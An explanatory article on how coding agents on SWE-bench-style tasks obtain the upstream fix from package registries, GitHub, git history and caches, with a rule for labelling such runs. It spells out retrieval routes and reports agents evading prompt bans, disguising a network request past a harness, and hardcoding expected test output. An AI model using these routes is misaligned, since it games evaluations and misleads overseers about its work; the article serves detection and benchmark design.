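# Coding agents that fetch upstream fixes from package registries and public code hosts

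## Why a bug-fix task taken from a public project has its answer online

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to read files, run commands, edit code and run tests until it submits a result. The harness is the program that runs the model, gives it the tools and enforces the rules of the task. People who build agents need many programming problems to train and evaluate them. Open-source software is a large source of these problems because thousands of projects report and fix their bugs in public. Each fixed bug comes with a user's description, a real codebase and a fix that the project accepted. The fix stays public, so an agent with internet access can look it up instead of working it out.

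### How a pull request becomes a task

A repository holds a project's files and their history, recorded as commits, each a saved state of the whole project. A user who finds a bug reports it in writing by opening an issue. A developer who has a fix proposes it in a pull request, which the maintainers merge into the project if they accept it. When a task is made from that fix, the project is called the upstream, a term that also covers its later commits and releases.

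With *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that later collections follow. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then split each change by file path. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other edits became the reference patch (many papers say "gold patch"), which is the task's model answer.

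The base commit is the state of the repository just before the repair. The agent gets the code from that commit and the text of the issue. Jimenez and colleagues left out comments posted after the pull request's first commit because later discussion could reveal the solution.

Next, the builders install the project at the base commit, add the test patch and run the tests, then apply the reference patch and run them again. They keep the task only if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second. These fail-to-pass tests are called the hidden tests because the agent does not see them. Grading also includes the tests that passed both times, to detect fixes that break something else. Of the 90,000 pull requests, 2,294 remained.

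One of the remaining tasks concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Its username check accepted names ending in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the reference patch, which changes the last characters of two search patterns in one file. Most fixes are larger, but the average in SWE-bench is still only 33 lines across 1.7 files.

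To make the project runnable, the builders also put it in a container, a disposable, isolated environment with the project's dependencies already installed. Setting this up used to be the slow part. For *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), professional engineers built the environments by hand. That benchmark starts from pairs of consecutive commits and rewrites the issue text, but it keeps the split into two patches and the fail-then-pass check. Of its tasks, 731 are public. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to write the setup recipe from each project's installation notes, which yielded 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

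Collections of these tasks have since grown. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) adds more than 120,000 tasks with fail-to-pass tests, in many languages, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes over 10,000 training environments built from pairs of issues and pull requests. At that scale nobody reviews every task by hand, and a weakness in the method for building the tasks affects all of them.

### One score for measuring and for training

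Grading repeats the trial run with the agent's patch in place of the reference patch. A task counts as solved if the patch applies and all the tests pass. A benchmark reports the percentage of tasks solved.

Reinforcement learning uses the same verdict to train the model. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in which the reward was 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they did not. In *SWE-World* (2026), the tests that supply the reward also determine the published benchmark result. Reusing the verdict makes sense because a test run takes few resources and gives a result that training can use directly. Gui (2026) also points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that the method scales because it needs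 no human judgment.

Another advantage of tests over a line-by-line comparison with the reference patch is that a good repair can pass even if it looks nothing like the original. But tests check only the final state of the code, so a patch that the agent copied gets the same score as one it reasoned out.

An agent is more certain to pass a task's hidden tests by copying the upstream fix, the change with which the project's developers solved the problem, than by writing its own. The upstream fix always passes, because the task would not exist otherwise, but an independent repair may fail even if it is correct. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that software engineers had screened for quality. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair could do without. For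 one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so an agent that repairs the bug properly but picks another name fails.

### An old repository and a current internet

The base commit holds the repository at a past date, often years ago, but the internet outside the container is current, and the project has long since fixed the bug. The upstream fix is available as a commit in the project's history, as a pull request page on the code host with the full change and its discussion, and in the releases made from the repaired code.

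Builders of these tasks need a merged repair to supply the reference patch and hidden tests, so the answer is public before the task exists. Jimenez and colleagues suggested a steady supply of new tasks so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. That is a good remedy for training exposure, but the answer to a bug repaired last week is already online too. The exceptions are tasks without a public upstream fix. Deng and colleagues made 276 tasks from private code bought from startups, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of synthetic tasks and repairs mined from repositories.

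None of this mattered much in 2023, when the models that Jimenez and colleagues tested had no command line or network access. They received the issue and some files chosen by a search program, and wrote a patch in one reply. The best of them, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The tasks are still built in much the same way, but the systems working on them now have a shell and often network access.

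How an agent gets at the fix depends on a few pieces of ordinary software infrastructure:

- A **code host** is a public service that holds repositories, issues and pull requests. GitHub is the one that most of these tasks come from. Anyone can read a public project there, including every commit since the base commit.
- A **package registry** is a public service from which developers install finished packages: PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, the Go module proxy for Go. Installation tools contact it automatically.
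- A **release** is, in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, a snapshot of a project at a particular point in time, with a version number. Registries normally keep old and new releases side by side.
- A **source archive** is a bundle of a release's raw source code. PyPI also carries source distributions, which add the information that an installer needs. Either one lets a reader open the repaired file and compare it with the broken one.
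- A **lockfile** records exactly which packages an installation used. npm's *package-lock.json* stores each package's version, the address it came from and a hash of its contents, so that a later installation produces the same set. It governs installations that follow it. The registry goes on serving every other version to whoever asks.

The target package is the library under repair, as released on a registry. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to agents downloading fixes this way, because Jimenez and colleagues chose its projects from the most downloaded packages on PyPI to get good documentation and tests. All 12 projects therefore publish their releases on PyPI, where an agent can easily download later versions. If nobody installs an application from a registry, an agent can only look for the fix on the code host.

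Agents have several legitimate uses for internet access, which makes cutting it off a harder choice. A test may need a package that the container lacks, or the bug may depend on how a dependency behaves, so the agent may need to read that dependency's source or release notes. Some issues make little sense without the web. For example, 32% of the SWE-bench tasks from the plotting library matplotlib have images embedded as links. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) banned web retrieval from its evaluations anyway, accepting that agents would lose some of this context. *VulnBump* (2026) tests agents on replacing dependencies that have known security flaws, so it leaves the package registries open and blocks only GitHub and its mirrors.

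Commercial coding agents reflect these needs, and *BeyondSWE* (2026) notes that they increasingly include web search. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a cloud session of Claude Code can reach package registries and GitHub by default, and has built-in tools for reading issues and fetching the changes in a pull request. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs behind a firewall that by default allows access to the registries of twelve programming languages. By contrast, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the cloud version of Codex installs dependencies over the network during a setup phase, after which the agent works offline unless the user allows network access. Reading a pull request is therefore normal work for an agent in two of these products, and when the task was made from that pull request, reading it reveals the fix.

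### Fetching, remembering and finding locally

An agent may fetch the upstream fix, the model may have memorized it during training, or the fix may already be in the container. All three routes produce the same passing patch but need different remedies, and people who discuss "contamination" or "leakage" often don't distinguish between them.

**Remembering** a fix requires no access to outside sources. Models are routinely trained on public repositories, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch, or exact wording from the problem statement, for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the Django username fix from the task's ID alone. Network restrictions can't prevent recall, and it is hard to call it misconduct. Gui counts it as honest work because the model has the knowledge before the run begins.

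**Finding locally** results from a fault in how someone built the container. Builders usually clone the whole upstream repository and reset it to the base commit. As Gui explains, git (the program that manages the history) does not delete later commits when that happens, so the fix can remain on disk for an agent that knows where to look. The fix can also be outside the version history, so *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also masked other installed copies of the target package, download caches and stray patch files. Even a system tool can provide a clue. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a task built on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for handling data. The container came with a newer version of jq in which the bug no longer occurred, and the agent concluded that a fix must exist.

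**Fetching** means that the agent gets the answer over the network during the run, from a registry, a code host or some other page. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports it in 312 of 439 networked runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, but in only 4 of 445 with Claude models. The Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), separates leaks built into the environment from lookups that the agent chooses to make, and argues that cleaning up the starting environment cannot fully prevent the lookups. That seems right as long as the network stays open, because a builder can delete future commits from the starting environment but not from GitHub.

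SWE-Bench Pro resists memorisation fairly well, even though agents can look up its answers. Deng and colleagues took its public tasks from projects under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source, because they expected companies to keep such code out of their training data. OpenAI found no model that could recite a complete reference patch from the benchmark. But Jain found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, mostly from the public web and otherwise from git history left in the container.

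A model's partial memory of a project can also help it find a fix online. While working on another Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a certain parameter was added in about version 4.1. That memory doesn't include the fix, but a model with access to a package registry could use it to choose which release to download. Blocking one source can lead an agent to try another. Gui's containers had no network access and no later commits, but nearly every model tested still searched git's internal storage and then the rest of the disk.

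## How agents obtain the fix from registries and code hosts

An invented Python package, tablelib, makes the routes easier to compare. It reads tables from text files, and has its repository on GitHub and its releases on PyPI. On 3 March 2025 the latest release, 2.3.0, drops the last row of any file that does not end in a line break. A user reports the bug in an issue. A developer starts from that day's commit, changes four lines in `tablelib/reader.py`, adds a test for the missing row and opens pull request 412. The maintainers merge it on 10 March and publish release 2.3.1 on 14 March.

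Someone later makes a task from this pull request. The base commit is the one from 3 March, the reference patch is the four changed lines, and the new test becomes the hidden test. The agent gets the issue text and a container with the checkout, which holds the repository's files as of the base commit. The task's builder has installed tablelib in editable mode, as developers usually do, so Python loads the package directly from the checkout and an edit to `reader.py` takes effect the next time a test runs.

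An agent that starts work in 2026 can get the fix from the registry, in release 2.3.1 or later, or from the code host, where the pull request was public even before it was merged.

### Through a package registry

To download a newer release, the agent needs a version number. The checkout's files usually give the old one, and `pip index versions tablelib` lists the releases on PyPI. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its language models, includes real examples of such steps. In one, Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, was adding a return type where none belonged. The agent guessed that a later version had fixed this and used pip to list Sphinx's versions.

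From there, the shortest way to get the fix is to run `pip install tablelib==2.3.1`. pip removes the existing 2.3.0 installation's link to the checkout and puts the 2.3.1 files in site-packages, the folder where Python keeps installed packages. It leaves the checkout itself unchanged, so the container now has two copies of `reader.py`, a broken one in the checkout and a repaired one in site-packages. The test results depend on which one Python loads.

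Python searches a list of folders in order and takes the first match. Site-packages comes near the end of that list, and what comes before it depends on the project's layout and on how the agent starts the tests:

- If the package folder is directly inside the repository's top folder, and the agent runs `python -m pytest` from there, the top folder is searched early. Python loads the checkout, and installing 2.3.1 changes nothing.
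- If the agent runs plain `pytest`, Python does not add the top folder by itself. pytest adds folders of its own, depending on where the test files and their configuration are, so some projects still load the checkout and others load 2.3.1.
- If the project keeps its package one level down, in a folder named `src`, neither command finds it there unless the project's settings add that folder. Python goes on to site-packages and loads 2.3.1.

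When Python loads tablelib 2.3.1, the bug disappears even if the agent has not edited any code. This can happen by accident if the agent installs another package that requires tablelib 2.3.1 or newer, because pip automatically replaces the editable installation. The agent may then report success for an edit that had no effect.

Go always builds a project's own packages from the working folder, so a downloaded release of the same project never replaces them. The download still goes into a cache on disk, where the agent can read it.

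Agents also install releases to read their source code. One of Xiaomi's examples concerns a bug in pytest, which on Windows converted paths to lower case and then failed to import certain configuration files. To look for a more recent fix, the agent installed pytest 5.4.3 and inspected its source.

An agent can read a release without installing it by running `pip download`, unpacking the archive and comparing the whole folder with the checkout. For tablelib, the comparison shows everything the developers merged between 3 March and 14 March, including the four lines of the fix and the new version number. If the agent downloads the newest release instead, it has to find those four lines among a year or more of unrelated changes. The first release after the fix is therefore the most useful, so it helps to list the versions before downloading anything.

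Source distributions often include the project's test folder, so the archive for version 2.3.1 may contain the hidden test as well as the fix. Wheels, the ready-to-install format that pip prefers, usually leave the tests out.

Once the agent has the files, it can copy `reader.py` over the broken version. Copying another project's source code into one's own repository is called vendoring, though here the code comes from a later version of the same project. The copied file may not work with the older code around it. If the developers also moved a helper function between 3 and 14 March, the new `reader.py` will try to import something that the old checkout doesn't have. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes similar copying of code that was already in the container. In one run, the agent recovered the target code from a parallel source folder and then had to deal with import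 errors. In another, it copied the implementation from `build/lib`, a folder that Python's build tools leave behind.

Python packages also come from sources other than PyPI. The conda package manager has its own collections and installs into site-packages as pip does, so the same import rules apply. Linux distributions such as Debian also package many Python libraries. Their copies go into the system Python's folder, which a separate Python environment normally does not search, but the agent can read them there or fetch the source with `apt-get source`. Version numbers are less reliable for these packages because distributions often apply a fix to an older release and keep the old number, so a Debian package labelled 2.3.0 could contain the fix from 2.3.1.

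Some packages also include copies of other packages. For example, pip includes a copy of requests, a library for web requests that is one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. An agent that upgrades pip during a task from requests gets a more recent copy of the target package, whether or not it meant to.

### Through the code host

The code host has the fix in a more convenient form because pull request 412 contains only the four lines and the new test, whereas a release mixes the fix with other changes.

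The agent first has to find the pull request, which it can do using search terms from the task. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, reproduces a run on a task from fastify-http-proxy, a JavaScript package that forwards web requests. The agent searched for the exact wording of the feature request through GitHub's API, which lets programs query the site. GitHub makes such searches easy for developers, who often need to check whether someone has already reported a problem. For tablelib, a search for the issue's title would return the issue, and its page would link to pull request 412.

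An agent that knows a pull request's number can get the change with one request. GitHub's API returns a list of the files in the pull request, with a diff for each one (the lines removed and added). Jain shows an agent using this on a task from Apache Druid, an analytics database. The agent requested the files of the merged pull request, number 14092, kept only the lines with file names, and then reproduced the fix. The response also contained the diffs, but even the file names help, since finding where to edit is a large part of the work in a codebase of that size.

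GitHub also serves the complete diff as plain text. The Qwen team's example is a task from Cloudflare's Terraform provider, a plug-in that lets administrators manage Cloudflare services through configuration files. The agent recognised from the title of pull request 2388 that it fixed the problem. It then requested the diff from the GitHub server that delivers diffs, and only had to work out how to apply it.

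An agent can also fetch a single file. If it already suspects `reader.py`, it can download the current version from GitHub with `curl`, a program for making web requests, and compare it with the checkout. An agent in one of Xiaomi's examples did this with `core.py` from Astropy, an astronomy library. The agent needs only the file's path, which is usually the same in both versions, and doesn't have to find the issue or pull request.

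Cloning with `git clone` at a depth of one downloads the whole project in its newest state only, which is enough to read the repaired file. A full clone also downloads the history, including the commit that made the repair. In a Matplotlib task about hidden axis labels that reappeared, an agent cloned the latest version and inspected `axis.py`. The newest state, like the newest release on the registry, may differ greatly from the checkout, so copying the whole file would be risky.

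Reconnecting the local repository avoids some of that trouble. A repository normally stores the address of the copy it came from, called a remote. Task builders often delete the remotes, along with the branches and tags that lead to later commits, as the Qwen team did when training the model described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Late in training, agents began to restore the address with `git remote add`, or to download the history with `git clone` or `curl`. For tablelib, the agent would add the project's GitHub address and run `git fetch` to download every commit up to the present. It could then display the commit of 10 March with `git show` or apply it with `git cherry-pick`. GitHub also lets git fetch a pull request by its number, so the agent could get number 412 even if the maintainers had deleted the developer's branch.

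Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes one such run from start to finish. The company Superconductor built a benchmark from its own merged pull requests, and one solution by the coding model Composer 2.5 looked suspiciously close to the original. According to the work log, the agent had searched the pull requests with GitHub's command-line tool, fetched the main branch, found the exact commit and cherry-picked it.

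Sometimes an agent does not need to reconnect the repository because it still contains the later commits. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo collection, the implementation was still on the main branch. Removing it does not stop agents from fetching the fix over the network. In the same report, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 full rewards on tasks from SWE-rebench V2.

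Agents can also find the fix outside the project's code host. Django keeps its bug reports on its own website, and in one of Xiaomi's examples an agent read a ticket's change history there to find the fix that the developers had applied. The benchmark itself can be another source. Published benchmarks include the reference patches and hidden tests because other people need them for grading, and people copy them. Jain found an agent that had come across a mirror page of SWE-bench containing both. For tablelib, such a page would list the four changed lines and the new test under the task's ID, so the agent would not have to work out which pull request contained the fix.

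### Where the fetched fix ends up

The grader usually receives a patch, which is the difference between the repository's files at the end of the run and at the base commit. A fetched fix can stay outside the repository, in which case the patch does not contain it. The agent can copy it into the patch, or read it and write its own version. Most of the routes can lead to more than one of these results:

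| Route for tablelib | Stays outside the repository | Copied into the patch | Read and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install release 2.3.1 | Tests load the installed copy, and the patch is empty | Agent copies `reader.py` from site-packages | Agent reads the installed file and edits the checkout |
| Unpack the archive or clone the project | Agent points Python at the new folder | Agent copies `reader.py` from that folder | Agent compares the two versions and edits the checkout |
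| Reconnect the repository | Fetched commits stay in git's storage, with no effect on tests | Agent cherry-picks the commit of 10 March | Agent displays the commit and edits the checkout |
| Request the diff of pull request 412 | Saved diff has no effect on tests | Agent applies the diff | Agent reads the diff and writes a similar change |
| Fetch only `reader.py` | File in a temporary folder normally has no effect on tests | Agent saves it over the broken file | Agent reads it and edits the checkout |

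A fix that stays outside the repository helps only if the grader runs the tests in the agent's own container. It is also the easiest to recognise afterwards, because a passing run with an empty or irrelevant patch is hard to explain any other way. A copied fix produces a patch that closely matches the reference patch, although an honest repair may also match it if the change is only four lines. When an agent has read the fix and rewritten it, the patch can look like independent work, and the evidence that the agent read the fix is in the trajectory.

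Rajendhran's audit found that 49 of 339 solutions to Superconductor's tasks came from agents that had retrieved the original solution, some from local git history and some from GitHub. The agent reused the original directly in 32 of these cases, and in the other 17 it inspected the original and relied on it without copying. A check for copied text alone would therefore probably have missed about a third of the cases, at least on these ten pull requests.

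Agents can also use the hidden tests without seeing the fix. Jain describes an agent that obtained the test files and hardcoded the expected error message. The equivalent in tablelib would be a special rule for the one file that the new test reads. The patch would pass, but users would still lose their last rows.

In the jq case, the container had a newer copy of the program without the bug. The case doesn't fit the table, because the agent learned that a fix existed before it fetched anything. According to Jain, that discovery pushed the agent towards searching for the fix rather than working one out. An agent can use a repaired program even without its source, by running it on any input to see the correct output. A copy of tablelib 2.3.1 that an unrelated tool had installed in the container would help in the same way.

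### When the answer is a whole release or program

A newer release contains the answer to a bug-fix task along with other changes, but in some tasks the whole release is the answer. *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) tests whether agents can upgrade a Python package from one release to the next, with 155 upgrade steps across nine packages, including Flask, pytest and urllib3. The agent gets the old code and a specification, which a language model wrote from the release notes and the code changes. After each step, the agent continues from its own result. The builders grade each step with the new release's whole test suite. Tests that fail or cannot run on the old release but pass on the new one measure the upgrade, and the others show whether the agent has broken something that worked before.

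If tablelib were in this benchmark, one step would be the upgrade from 2.3.0 to 2.3.1. The prompt names the package and both versions, so an agent with access to PyPI would know what to download and would not have to separate the fix from the other changes, because the task asks for all of them. To guard against this, the prompt forbids fetching any outside resource, and the harness disables web search and package installation. The sandbox also blocks some registry and code-host addresses, including PyPI's, and the code goes into a separate container for grading.

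The scores suggest that agents did not routinely obtain the next release. The real release by definition passes all of the tests that measure the upgrade, while the best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 60.8% of them. Agents therefore did not usually copy the whole release, though they could still have looked at a single file occasionally.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) sets a larger task. The agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. All are open source, so a complete solution for each is on a code host. The agent may run the compiled program any number of times, so the kind of comparison that happened by accident in the jq case is part of the method here.

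Unlike in SWE-Chain, the agent has to work out which project it is dealing with, but it can often do so from the program itself. In early trials with open internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified one program as tui-journal, a terminal journaling tool, and cloned its source from GitHub. Agents that did this could typically identify the project from the program's help text, and after cloning the source they only needed a script to compile it.

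Yang and colleagues first tried allowing internet access while forbidding particular behaviour in the prompt. They found that more capable models got around the instructions, for example by downloading the source through a package manager instead of directly from GitHub. To measure this, they gave four models unrestricted access, told them not to cheat, and had nine language-model judges read each trajectory. A task counted as cheating if at least five judges found that the agent had looked up source code or submitted a wrapper around the original program. The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs.

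The differences between models may partly reflect how long each one worked, since an agent that makes few model calls has few chances to look anything up. In the main experiment, which had no internet access, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls per task and GPT 5 mini averaged 15.

Agents mostly used the same routes as in the tablelib example, but in other languages. They cloned repositories, ran `cargo install` for Rust programs and `go get` for Go programs, or used `apt-get source`. Some read the caches where these package managers keep downloaded source code. Much of the disagreement among the judges was about these caches, because the caches also hold the source of ordinary dependencies. On a Rust program called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the cached code of several libraries that handlr uses, but not of handlr itself. Five judges called this a violation and four did not. For the three models with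 substantial rates, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks.

Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not prevent the lookups by instruction or detect them reliably, so they turned off internet access. They also stopped building each program in the container that the agent later uses. Their clean-up scripts had removed the source code but often missed caches and build files, which agents then found. The final version copies only the finished program and its documentation into a new container, where the agent has permission to run the program but not to read its contents.

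The prompt still forbids looking up the source, mainly so that agents don't waste steps on attempts that cannot work. In long runs, an agent may lose even that instruction, because the harness replaces the conversation with a summary when the agent's working memory fills up. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, checked whether these summaries kept ProgramBench's three rules, which forbid copying the reference program, forbid internet access, and require an original implementation. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

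## Deciding which fetches count as taking the answer

Running `pip install pytest` adds a missing test tool in a Django task but may download the fix in a pytest task. Anyone who labels runs therefore has to know the task as well as the command. They also have to decide whether the score is meant to measure how well an agent works out a fix from the issue and the base commit, or how well it resolves an issue with everything a developer could look up today. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow broad access, as long as the people running them decide what they want to measure, design the harness around that and report the setup. The rule below is for scores meant to measure how well an agent works out fixes.

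### A labelling rule

Four questions, taken in this order, settle most runs:

1. What did the agent request? A request for the upstream's later code, a page about the change or the benchmark's answer files needs a closer look. So does any installation that could bring in a newer copy of the target package.
2. What came back? A blocked request, an error page or an empty search result gives nothing away.
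3. Did the response contain the fix, or part of it? The hidden tests count as part of it, and so do the names of the files to edit.
4. Could the submitted patch depend on it?

The labeller marks a run *ordinary* if the agent neither sought the fix nor came across it, *attempted* if it sought the fix and got nothing useful, and *obtained* if it read, copied or ran the fix. For obtained runs, the labeller also notes whether the patch's dependence on the fix is shown, possible or ruled out. Ruling out dependence requires firm evidence, such as a record that the agent made its last edit before the fix arrived. A passing run should not count as solved if dependence is shown or possible.

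*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding model from Microsoft, reproduces an example run. The task came from Django's pull request 14122, about sorting in grouped database queries. At step 27 the agent asked GitHub's API for the files in that pull request, and the response included the code change and the hidden test. At step 31 the agent tried to run the hidden test by name, although the test does not exist at the base commit. Its patch makes the same change as the reference patch. The agent therefore obtained the answer, and it is at least possible that its patch depended on it. Kim and colleagues call the run effective, meaning that the behaviour could plausibly have changed the reward. The run passed, which is hard to reconcile with their main text's statement that hacking led to no solves.

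It is hard to show from a single run that an agent depended on a fetched fix, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a frontier model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The copying was therefore unnecessary on about two thirds of the tasks, though the model may have remembered some of the fixes. Counting every such pass as a failure would understate what the model can do, so it is better to run those tasks again with the fix out of reach.

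Comparisons between two systems need an extra precaution. *Ouroboros* (2026), a report on a coding agent, drops a task if either system reached the reference solution. Dropping these tasks reversed the interpretation of the raw gap between the two systems. The rule treats both systems alike, but the remaining tasks may be easier than the original set, since Gui found that attempts to recover the answer are concentrated in hard problems.

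### Where published definitions differ

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes "solution artifact retrieval" from "external fix lookup". An agent retrieves a solution artifact when it gets or applies the actual change, such as a pull request's diff or a patch file. External fix lookup means searching outside sources for information specific to the solution, including issues, commits, bug trackers and package archives. In the team's training data, 72% of runs with artifact retrieval passed, compared with 62% of runs with external lookup and 60% of all runs. The pass rate for lookup is close to the overall rate, which suggests that many searches found nothing useful. However, the correlations are weak, and the agents chose when to search, so the differences may partly reflect which tasks they searched on. The distinction also works poorly for registries. Release 2.3.1 of tablelib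 contains the same four lines as the diff of pull request 412, yet downloading the release counts as external lookup.

In Kim and colleagues' numbered codes, RH1 covers a network request for the upstream change behind the task, where both the repository and the issue or pull request number can be derived from the task's ID. RH2 covers any download from a code host, but it is only used to select runs for review. RH4 applies if the agent read the fix through a hidden channel and the submitted patch reflects it. RH5 applies if the agent gets hidden tests, even if it never uses them. No code specifically covers package registries, so an agent that downloads a later release is covered only if its patch reflects the fix.

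Gui counts an agent as cheating when it reaches information from after the base commit or information that encodes the answer. Severity depends on how far the action departs from what an engineer could legitimately reach, so requesting the fix from GitHub is rated least severe and searching the system's package caches most severe. That order makes sense for someone worried about an agent going through a developer's computer. It is of little help in correcting a score, because the least severe action can deliver the whole answer.

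*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study of three open models, uses the strictest definition. It has separate categories for upstream access, later commits in the local repository, memory and everything else, and marks each as successful, attempted or not attempted. Downloading the target package with pip counts as upstream access. Writing code from remembered upstream code also counts, but only thinking about that code does not.

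The same action can therefore get quite different verdicts:

| Action | *The Verification Horizon* | Kim and colleagues | Gui | Ludwig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the diff of the task's pull request | Solution artifact retrieval | Counts | Counts, lowest severity | Counts |
| Downloads a later release of the target package | External fix lookup | Counts if the patch reflects the fix | Counts as later information | Counts |
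| Runs `git log --all` | History mining | Reason for review only | Honest | Counts as an attempt |
| Writes the fix from memory | No category | No code | Honest | Counts |
| Requests the fix and is blocked | Not specified | Counts, but not as effective | Counts | Counts as an attempt |

The rule above treats memory the way Gui does. A remembered fix distorts the score, but the solution is to use different tasks rather than to label the agent's network use differently.

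### Hard cases

Installing a missing test tool is ordinary, and Ludwig and colleagues told their agents that they could install tools. If pip also replaces the target package with a fixed release, the run remains ordinary as long as the agent never opens or runs the new files. If the agent's tests load them, the agent has seen the correct behaviour, and the run counts as obtained.

Sometimes the cause is a bug in another library. Suppose tablelib loses the last row because of a bug in linesplit, a helper library it uses. Upgrading linesplit is a sensible repair, and tablelib's developers could have chosen any release available on 3 March. A linesplit release from April is more doubtful, because linesplit's developers may have fixed the bug in response to tablelib's issue, in which case the release is the answer. Its date and release notes should show whether they did.

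In a task that asks for a dependency upgrade, downloading the new version is part of the work, but the agent should not fetch the commit in which the project adapted its own code to it. In SWE-Chain, however, the new release is the answer.

Upstream documentation for the base version is ordinary reading, but the current documentation or changelog may describe the repair. An entry saying that tablelib 2.3.1 keeps the last row adds nothing to the issue, but one that names the repaired function reveals part of the answer. Kim and colleagues kept the code and tests of one training task fixed and rewrote only its description. Their model solved the task in half of its attempts when the description gave precise behaviour, and in all of them when the description named the class and method and included a failing example. This result comes from one task and a small model, but it is a good reason to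 count file and function names as part of the fix.

The agent may open links in the issue because they are part of the task. Kim and colleagues exempt data files linked in the issue and repositories that the reporter made to reproduce the bug. But linked pages can change, and if someone has since added a comment with the developers' fix to a linked discussion, an agent that reads the comment has obtained the fix, regardless of what it was looking for.

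A run still counts as obtained if the agent reads the fix and then writes something else, because the agent may have learned which file to edit or that its own idea would work. Ludwig and colleagues count upstream access even when the agent says it is only "for reference", though they call the access successful only if the information plausibly helped. The clearest exception is an agent that finishes its patch and then compares it with upstream. Its pass can stand as long as the comparison doesn't lead to another edit.

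A run also counts as a pass if the fetch was blocked, because a blocked fetch cannot have contributed to the patch. In one run that Gui describes, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg had fixed the bug and tried to download the repaired file. When that failed, it looked for later commits in the repository, found none and worked out a fix from the code. This run is labeled "attempted". Such runs are worth reporting separately because they show what the agent might do on an open network.

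### The case for allowing upstream lookup

Developers who hit a bug in a public library normally check whether someone has already fixed it. They search the issues, upgrade the library or copy the change into the older version they use. A user could reasonably complain if an agent spent an hour rewriting a fix that was already published. Gui gives requests to upstream the lowest severity because such commands are common in ordinary work.

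The agent's instructions also matter. The default prompt that Ludwig and colleagues used neither allowed nor forbade outside solutions. When they added an explicit ban, attempts to look up solutions on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from most runs to about one in seven or fewer. Much of the lookup under the default prompt was probably not defiance, and "cheating" is a harsh word for it because no rule had been stated.

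Even so, lookup changes what the score measures. The task uses a bug that has already been fixed to stand in for one that hasn't. An agent that passes by finding the published fix has shown that it can search, but that is little evidence of how it will handle a bug in private code or one that a user reported this morning. Both abilities are useful, but if a single score mixes them, a buyer or researcher can't tell which one improved. A team that wants to measure lookup can build tasks for it, allow it openly and report the result separately. For the same reason, the labels above record where the information came from, without assigning blame or judging whether the agent disobeyed an instruction.

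### Finding fetches in a trajectory

The easiest method is to search the trajectory for commands such as `curl`, `git clone`, `git remote add`, `pip download` and `go get`. Most matches are false alarms. Kim and colleagues used broad rules that covered fetching, test tampering and other forms of hacking. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, but a review by language models confirmed only 31 of those flags (5.7%). Ordinary debugging with git, downloads linked in the issue and new regression tests caused many of the false alarms. Tasks from the requests library also naturally contain web addresses.

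Command patterns also miss some fetches. An agent can download a file with a few lines of Python, or use a web tool that runs outside the container and leaves no shell command. Dan and colleagues found a run in which Gemini disguised a request to the Go module proxy as traffic to the model's own server, although the harness refused the request. Checking network logs and the results of commands helps with these cases. Dan and colleagues scan for fetches that returned content, which excludes failed ones, and for writes to package directories and module caches. The Qwen team's monitor, described in *The Verification Horizon*, records network access and opened files along with the commands. A reviewing agent regularly reads a sample of runs to find new patterns, since agents may change their methods as they improve.

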